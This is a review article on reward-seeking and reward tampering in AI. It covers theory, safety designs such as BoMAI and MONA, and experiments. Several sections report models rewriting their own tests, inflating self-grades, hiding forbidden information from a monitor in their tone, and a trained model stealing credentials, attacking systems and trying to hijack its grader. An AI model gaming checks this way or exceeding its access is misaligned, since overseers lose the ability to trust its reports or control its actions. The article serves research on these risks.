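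The safety organisation Redwood Research has extended the theory to "fitness-seekers", a family of AIs that includes reward-seekers. Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking and its relatives are plausible because they are simple goals that need no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode (the present training task). Another kind might want reinforcement for each individual action.

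At the 5% probability assumed earlier for the proximal model, an AI that cares only about a 200-step episode would not run the camera test, and it would have even less reason to spend years securing its reward. A model can therefore seek reward without meeting the conditions of the 2022 argument.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested language models for reward-seeking. They define this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves like one that tries to do what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the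 model believe that the two differed.

Researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3, neither of which had received safety training. They trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the second copy's documents, the roles were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could complete its task only by using the tool.

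| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the difference in log-odds. Højmark and colleagues use the same scale for their tests of coding style. In those tests, documents made the grader and another authority disagree about harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The influence of these three relative to one another changed much less.

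Two beliefs are necessary because results with only one would be ambiguous. A model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. The researchers found that models made such inferences in early experiments. Teaching the model that the authorities have conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The main evidence about ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

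Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasons about graders without saying so, and does this more as training goes on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. In this case, at least, thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, and Turner's own account predicts that training will strengthen such thinking when it helps in this way.

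None of this shows why a model cares about its grader. The definition deliberately covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect another goal. Reading the model's reasoning may not show this either. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how models reason about being tested or monitored. In OpenAI's version of the post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that by the end of training this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that they couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

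A model can follow the grader's preferences without taking control of the reward channel. If it is honest because it believes the grader rewards honesty, it earns its reward in the intended way. The promise experiment gave the models no opportunity to forge a score, so it can't show whether they aimed at the grader's real judgement or just the score they received.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of task, since a model may think about graders when programming but not in conversation. One critic who uses the newest models every day accepts the experimental results but finds that the models don't try to score well in ordinary work. The critic attributes most of their everyday faults to fixed habits. For instance, a model may agree that a user dislikes its style and still be unable to drop it, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would adapt.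 On this view, the same network has the kind of reflexes Turner describes and can also search for what scores well, as Cohen describes, but it does so mainly when a task looks like a test.

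## Designs that remove one of the premises

Value reinforcement learning and current-reward-function optimisation change what a planning agent maximises. Other proposals remove a different premise of the argument that advanced agents take control of their reward. Michael Cohen, lead author on the 2022 version of that argument, worked on all of these other proposals except MONA.

| Design | Premise it removes | Main cost |
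|---|---|---|
| Boxed myopic agent | the agent plans for the distant future | the guarantee holds only eventually |
| MONA | the agent learns from the later results of its actions | no strategies that surprise the overseer |
| Pessimistic agent | the agent tests uncertain explanations | little exploration, and a mentor on call |
| Imitator | the agent chooses actions for their reward | performance close to the demonstrator's |
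| Penalised reward learner | the agent is free to depart from human behaviour | the penalty may not hold in new situations |
| Scientist AI | the system pursues goals | people or other systems must do the acting |

### A short horizon inside a box

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards gains nothing from a takeover that would take years. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses this in a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI acts in episodes of limited length and maximises only the current episode's reward. It runs on an isolated computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its messages and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the rewards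 it was maximising are already fixed.

BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, with a probability proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. The proof requires that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. That takes far more hypotheses than any real machine could compute with.

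The room alone does not rule out reward tampering. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that alters the memory cell where the computer stores the episode's reward. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI can't tell whether its reward is the number the operator enters (the distal model) or the number in the cell (the proximal model). A causal diagram of the room would show no path from the outside world to the episode's rewards, but BoMAI plans with its own model, which might include such a path.

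Cohen and colleagues therefore adjust the prior. A model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which an episode's rewards depend on outside events has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. With β = 0.1, fifty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 10⁵⁰.

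"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls a model benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent caused during that episode. The paper proves that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI plans with a benign model in every episode after some point. It calls BoMAI "asymptotically unambitious" in this sense.

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but not the specific claim about tampering. The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door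 opens long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but this is only an intuition.

The operator is also in the room and is part of the reward channel. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, and it could also make threats. Cohen and colleagues think operators could handle both. To check an answer, an operator could ask in a later episode for the best argument against it. If BoMAI made a threat about the outside world, the operator could make it empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. The box therefore limits what BoMAI would do to control its reward, but doesn't remove its incentive to control it.

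### Approval in place of results

*MONA*, the work of a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar, shortens the horizon to a single step and needs no sealed room. In state s, the agent learns to take the action

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary agent would add the rewards that actually follow. As in decoupled approval, the agent's foresight comes from the overseer, so training favours a long plan only if each step looks good to the overseer beforehand.

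The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

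In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed the same, at about the highest level an agent can reach without using nationality.

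The ordinary agent hid the information in its tone even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, so the monitor had less to do with this than it might seem. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third task involved tampering with a sensor. An agent on a grid with two blocks earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could park one block in front of the camera, then push in both and earn nearly twice as much. An agent with a long horizon did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval noisier, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they could still find a horizon at which it did so without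 blocking the camera.

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as code that simply lists the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever approves its actions. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its "Move 37" looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. The researchers propose the method for later systems whose plans people can no longer judge by their results, and don't recommend it for today's.

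### Assuming the worst

In the 2022 argument, the agent covers its camera to find out which explanation of its reward is right. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that would avoid such a test even with a very long future ahead of it. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models:

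$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

Suppose the set includes both the distal and the proximal model, and honest work earns 0.8 per step in either. The agent could test which model is right by covering the camera. This would raise the reward to 1 in the proximal model, but in the distal model it would lose some reward and gain nothing. The worst case of testing is therefore worse than the worst case of honest work, however many steps remain. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal and "reassuring" argument that needs more rigour. One gap is that an accident could rule out the distal model without the agent testing it, for example if a passer-by blocked the camera and the reward followed the image.

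An agent that never takes risks may learn very little, so this agent has a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The agent lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a "doom" model that matches the true world until E occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is its prior probability, then

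$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The proof relies on the fact that, until E happens, the doom model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it relative to the truth. If β is close enough to 1, the doom model stays in the set. Any plan that leads straight to E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that checking whether E has occurred doesn't take too much computation.

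The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the doom model has a prior probability of one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. For any fixed β, the guarantee covers only events simple enough for their doom models to carry sufficient weight. This limit also explains why the agent can still act even though every moment is unprecedented in some respect.

The agent gives up most exploration, so it has no guarantee of the best possible performance. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less, but they do not prove how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½. The mentor chooses by flipping a coin, while the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also expect the agent to exploit patterns that people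 overlook, but they have not proved this. Like BoMAI, the agent takes too much computation to run.

### Imitators that ask for help

A program that copies a person has no reward to seize. But a small mistake can lead it into situations the person would never have been in, where it has nothing to copy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) reduce this risk in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by having the program ask for help when it is unsure.

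The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model predicts left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, and another predicts 0.5 for each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.4 and asks with 0.1. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

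Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator becomes less likely to ask for help over time, and that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The proven bounds are much weaker than this result. They depend on the cube of 1/α, where α sets how implausible a model must be before the imitator ignores it. The travel agent used α = 10⁻¹⁴. By my calculation, the bound on bad events is then informative only for events that have a probability below e^(−10¹⁴) when the demonstrator is acting. The authors call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether better bounds exist. They also concede that a real person will never match any of the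 imitator's models exactly.

### Why a penalty for unusual behaviour can fail

Developers of language models combine imitation with reward. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty has a similar purpose to quantilisation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the new policy's behaviour would give that it is not the base policy:

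$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

Here β is the base policy and x is a complete course of behaviour. The penalty is infinite for anything the base policy would never do. But if the base policy would do something with probability 1 in 22,000, the penalty for doing it with certainty is only about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that the penalty may fail if the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do. Their theorem assumes an ideal imitator ξ that weights computable hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does. Suppose an event E occurs for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, some policy exceeds v at a cost, in bits, of at most

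$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, U is the agent's objective, ξ in the last term is the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound has no term for the demonstrators' good behaviour.

The proof uses hypotheses similar to the doom model. For every hypothesis about how people behave, another matches it until E and then predicts ruthless reward maximisation. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so a careful imitator must assign the second some probability. Doom models make the pessimistic agent cautious, whereas these hypotheses let the reward learner misbehave with little penalty. If the terms added up to 300 bits (208 nats), the penalty over a million actions would average about 0.0002 nats per action.

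More human data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Penalising total variation distance instead can be worse, because the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the flawed objective, even if the base policy copies people perfectly.

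Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model. Mixtral-8x7B played a teacher talking to a student, which the same base model also played, and the teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. It also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more exchanges. Nearly all of the budget it used went to the initial switch to silence. With 10 nats, it switched only partly.

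GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better:

| Comparison | First judged better | Second judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 85% | 15% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 89% | 11% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82% | 18% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time, even though the budget per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total rather than the average per word. The experiment supports the claim that reward learning leads to simple behaviours the imitator can't rule out. It doesn't show that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and staying silent is very different from taking control of a reward channel.

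The proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. Because this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, a policy that stays within a given divergence from the imitator also stays within that divergence from the demonstrator. The authors describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. A group of ordinary models that vote might approximate it, but the authors hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic.

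### A system that explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes an AI that is not an agent. One part of this "Scientist AI" generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

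Training a system to predict well doesn't by itself make it safe. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to make its own inputs predictable. Bengio's group wants to prevent this by keeping the training objective independent of anything the system does in the real world. *AI Safety* (2026) lists this "consequence-invariant training" as one of the design's distinctive features. The system could also answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world, so that it couldn't, for example, improve its score on an election forecast by swaying voters.

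The objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. The group therefore expects more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer, but to make a reward maximiser more dangerous. The 2025 paper argues for this without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on quantities that the paper argues should be small in practice. Testing those quantities and computing the correct probabilities efficiently are still open tasks.

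One reader objected in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a language model "merely" predicts the next word, so we can infer little from that description about whether a system is an agent. A powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and errors in its model of the world might act like lasting goals. The later theorem is partly a reply to this objection, but it covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself. Anyone could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step toward a goal and reporting the results back. Bengio's group acknowledges this and calls for security measures and laws to prevent it.

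### A proposal to forbid the agents

Three of the researchers behind these designs, Cohen, Bengio and Stuart Russell, have also called for regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) ask governments to prevent the most dangerous agents from existing. They target "long-term planning agents", which plan over a long horizon far more effectively than people do. If its designers can withhold its reward, such an agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

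Cohen and colleagues argue that tests, which regulators usually rely on, are unlikely to reveal this danger in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planners and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. Agents with very short horizons, such as BoMAI, would presumably fall outside the ban.

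The article has at least 32 citations in the Scopus database. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) shares its concern that agents may behave well only while being tested, but proposes regulating them according to how autonomously they operate. By 2025, however, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents that plan and act by themselves, according to Bengio's group.

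## Experiments with trained systems

Companies build their agents by training neural networks, so researchers can test whether trained systems take control of their reward when they get the chance. Most of these experiments date from 2024 or later. They use language models or agents that learn to move around simple grids.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether a system would take control of its reward, researchers have to put the reward channel within its reach. The system must also know about the channel or be able to discover it, and the REALab agents failed to discover it when their reward blocks were too far away. The system also needs a legitimate way to earn reward, because otherwise it gives up nothing by tampering.

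All these conditions are hard to meet at once. Telling a language model that it can edit its own score may suggest that it should. If researchers don't mention this, a model that leaves the score alone may lack the information that it could change it.

Researchers also have to distinguish tampering from other kinds of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering and are judged by a single test score. It records separately whether an agent alters the code that computes or reports the score and whether it looks at the held-out test data during training. Both raise the score, but looking at the test data doesn't require changing the scoring code.

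### Models that rewrite their own tests

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of tasks that the models could game. Afterwards, the models occasionally rewrote the code that computed their own reward. Milder cheating had therefore generalised to reward tampering. But a reward maximiser that understood the opportunity should have tampered almost every time, so rare tampering is weak evidence that the models were pursuing reward.

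Tampering becomes far more common when training rewards it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small language models to solve programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if the code passed every test. In one version of the training, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this.

| Model | Could edit the tests in training? | Rate of tampering afterwards | Problems solved with protected tests |
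|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The models rewrote the tests from the first training steps, but at first they wrote real checks, which their own solutions failed. Wu and Tang call this "failed hacking", though the early rewriting may also reflect a habit of writing tests alongside code. After about ten steps, the models turned to solving the problems and mostly failed. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

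Whether and how soon the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they could get honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to tampering. The researchers also limited how many of the 256 answers in each training step could count as correct. The lower they set the limit, from 50 down to 10, the sooner tampering returned. Ring and Orseau's threshold for using a delusion box also depends on honest reward, since an agent that gets less of it needs less confidence in the box. The networks in these experiments learned by trial and error and did not need to plan as a universal agent does for the effect to appear.

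Wu and Tang also used pairs of sentences on topics other than programming to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that is associated with taking shortcuts. This pattern tracked tampering more closely than the patterns for deception or for awareness of being evaluated. Reducing the reward for answers that strongly showed the shortcut pattern lowered the tampering rate to 25% for Phi-4-mini and 15% for Llama.

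The experiment shows that models can find an exploit during training and be rewarded for it until they do little else. It leaves open whether a model that had never been rewarded for tampering would work out where its reward comes from and tamper with it. The researchers gave the models access to the tests on purpose, and point out that protecting the tests would be simpler in practice.

### Models that grade themselves

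Africa and Ting proved that manipulation beats honest work if it is always available and always brings the maximum reward. Their experiment makes both assumptions true. A language model answers a question and then grades its answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade is the reward. In a second, the model still grades itself but gets an external reward based on how good the answer really is. In a third, it gets the same external reward without grading itself.

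In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds on three tasks: simple arithmetic, judging whether a film review is positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside the model, quality was about 0.20.

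Grades on the summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the rest may not be overconfidence. The quality measure was overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary may share few words with the reference. A model that graded summaries the way a teacher might would therefore appear to inflate its grades.

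When the grade is the reward, the quality of the answer doesn't affect it, so a model has no honest way to earn more reward and training doesn't encourage good answers. Unsurprisingly, Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

The result supports the lemma's prediction about what training will favour, in a case where the exploit is just writing a high number. It does not show whether a model would take extra steps to reach a protected reward channel. Africa and Ting also caution that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether developers deploy them.

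### Gridworlds for language models

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games for testing reinforcement learning agents. In some of the games, the reward the agent receives differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the games to text and had language models play them.

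One game is a direct test of tampering with observations. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make all the tomatoes look watered. The four models played it without any training on the game:

| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 | 7.8 |
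| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Three of the models received more observed than hidden reward, which is consistent with tampering. But the prompts described only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, so the models had not been told what the game rewarded. They could have produced the same gap by stepping onto the bucket by accident. An agent that understood what the bucket did and wanted observed reward should also have received an observed reward much closer to 55.

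Another game shows that an agent can appear to behave well because it misunderstands its situation. The agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal, and it should not avoid the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly the maximum hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the game shut it down, the model concluded that it must have picked up the object.

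Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four games. These did not include the tomato game, so the training results concern other kinds of reward hacking. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles, the models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The larger models collected about 22 points of observed reward this way and almost no hidden reward. Completing laps would have earned up to about 50 points of each kind of reward.

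The models therefore did badly even by the reward they were trained on. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models already being able to find the nearest reward when training began, so that they settled on it before trying anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied output didn't solve the problem. The arguments about universal agents assume that the agent finds the plan with the most reward, which these models failed to do.

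### Tampering where it hardly pays

Africa and Ting's models got the most reward by tampering, but the agents in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) would have earned more by finishing their task. In the main task, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and it earns almost 1 point if it is quick.

It also receives a "satiation" reward modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent satisfies it. If D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls:

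$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=D_0-D_T\le D_0=0.75$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total. The same limit holds with discounting.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this tampers with the input to the reward function. An agent that takes this action at the start immediately gets a reward of 0.75, but it can't get more than that in total if it never reaches the goal. On each of 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the agent could get at least 1.46 by tampering once or twice and also reaching the goal.

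Agents trained with PPO rarely found this solution. With the tampering action, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. Charging the agent for each use of the action solved the problem:

| Price per use | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
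| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

These agents had seven actions, so one that acted at random would tamper on about 14% of its steps. The agents tampered less often than that when their needs grew at the slower of two rates, and more often at the faster rate. Their behaviour remained close to random overall, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to wirehead. Metoyer cautiously concludes that they failed to learn the task and adjusted how often they tampered to the growth of their needs.

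One possible explanation is that an almost random agent already collects nearly all of the satiation reward, which drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this.

The study is unusually open about its mistakes. Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments, and the results failed to support 9 of 23 hypotheses. Several of these failures changed the interpretation:

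- Metoyer expected at least 20% of the runs that reached the goal and later failed to have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had, so tampering mostly prevented learning instead of displacing something the agents had learned.
- At a price of 0.1, Metoyer predicted that 17 of 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would learn the task. In fact 7 kept tampering, and all 20 learned it.
- Some agents without the tampering action repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to satisfy a need. Metoyer expected 12 of 20 runs in the second task to end this way at the fastest growth rate, but none did.
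- Metoyer thought that agents fell into this habit before they had found the goal. Starting them near the goal should then have cut the number of such runs from 9 of 20 to at most 4, but it was 10.

An analysis of incentives, like the one based on causal influence diagrams, describes what would benefit an agent that optimises well. Here it predicts that such an agent would tamper briefly and then finish its task. Metoyer's results show that removing the incentive to abandon a task doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will do the task. They are weak evidence about a competent planner, which would also have tampered, but harmlessly.

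### A large model trained on tasks it could cheat

The most realistic training run comes from Anthropic. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

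The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and then did worse things in simulated tests. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In a simulated cybersecurity task, it stole credentials, attacked another company's systems to get the answers and tried to hijack the grader. The version before this training never launched unauthorised attacks in these tests. In its written reasoning, Hacker-Opus expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

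Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that an advanced agent takes seriously the idea that only the reward signal matters. Hacker-Opus lends this assumption some support, since it pursued a score by means its developers would never have approved. The later steps of the argument require an agent with a long horizon, and Hacker-Opus does not support them. The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current episode, and it appeared aligned when there was no sign of a grader.

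### How natural the settings are

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, including reward hacking. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would carry over to real use.

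They rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the risk is real. Two studies found reward hacking, including cases where simple gaming developed into reward tampering that persisted despite standard countermeasures. But the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

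The same criticism applies to most of the later experiments. Wu and Tang gave their models write access on purpose, Africa and Ting let theirs choose their own reward, and Metoyer's agents had an action whose only function was to tamper. Hacker-Opus is less artificial because its training environments came from real use, although the researchers selected them for their flaws and simulated the attacks. The review includes only systems available up to mid-2025 and studies found by August 2025, so it does not cover Hacker-Opus or other recent models.

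Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically. Researchers can't let an agent seize a real reward channel to see whether it would. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. A weak rating could therefore mean that the risk is small, or that it is large but hard to study.

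### Whether tampering rises with capability

The theory predicts that an agent will tamper whenever tampering has the higher expected reward, so tampering need not rise steadily with capability. Greater skill makes tampering more likely to succeed, but it also raises the honest reward. For the chess agent, a failed attempt to rewire the sensor counts as a loss. If it wins 60% of its games and would succeed in rewiring the sensor 30% of the time, it plays honestly. A more skilled agent that wins 90% of its games and would succeed in rewiring 95% of the time rewires the sensor. If only its chess then improves, until it wins 99% of its games, it goes back to playing honestly. An agent in the real world, however, may have many tasks on which it can't get close to the maximum reward honestly.

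The available measurements mostly concern cheating in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models during tests of their hacking skills and counted any step outside the rules as cheating. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but there was no clear trend with capability. The institute concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Its figures are lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

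In one of these tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible to complete honestly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Wu and Tang's experiment had a similar condition, in which correct solutions were scarce. AISI also found that the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when asked about it.

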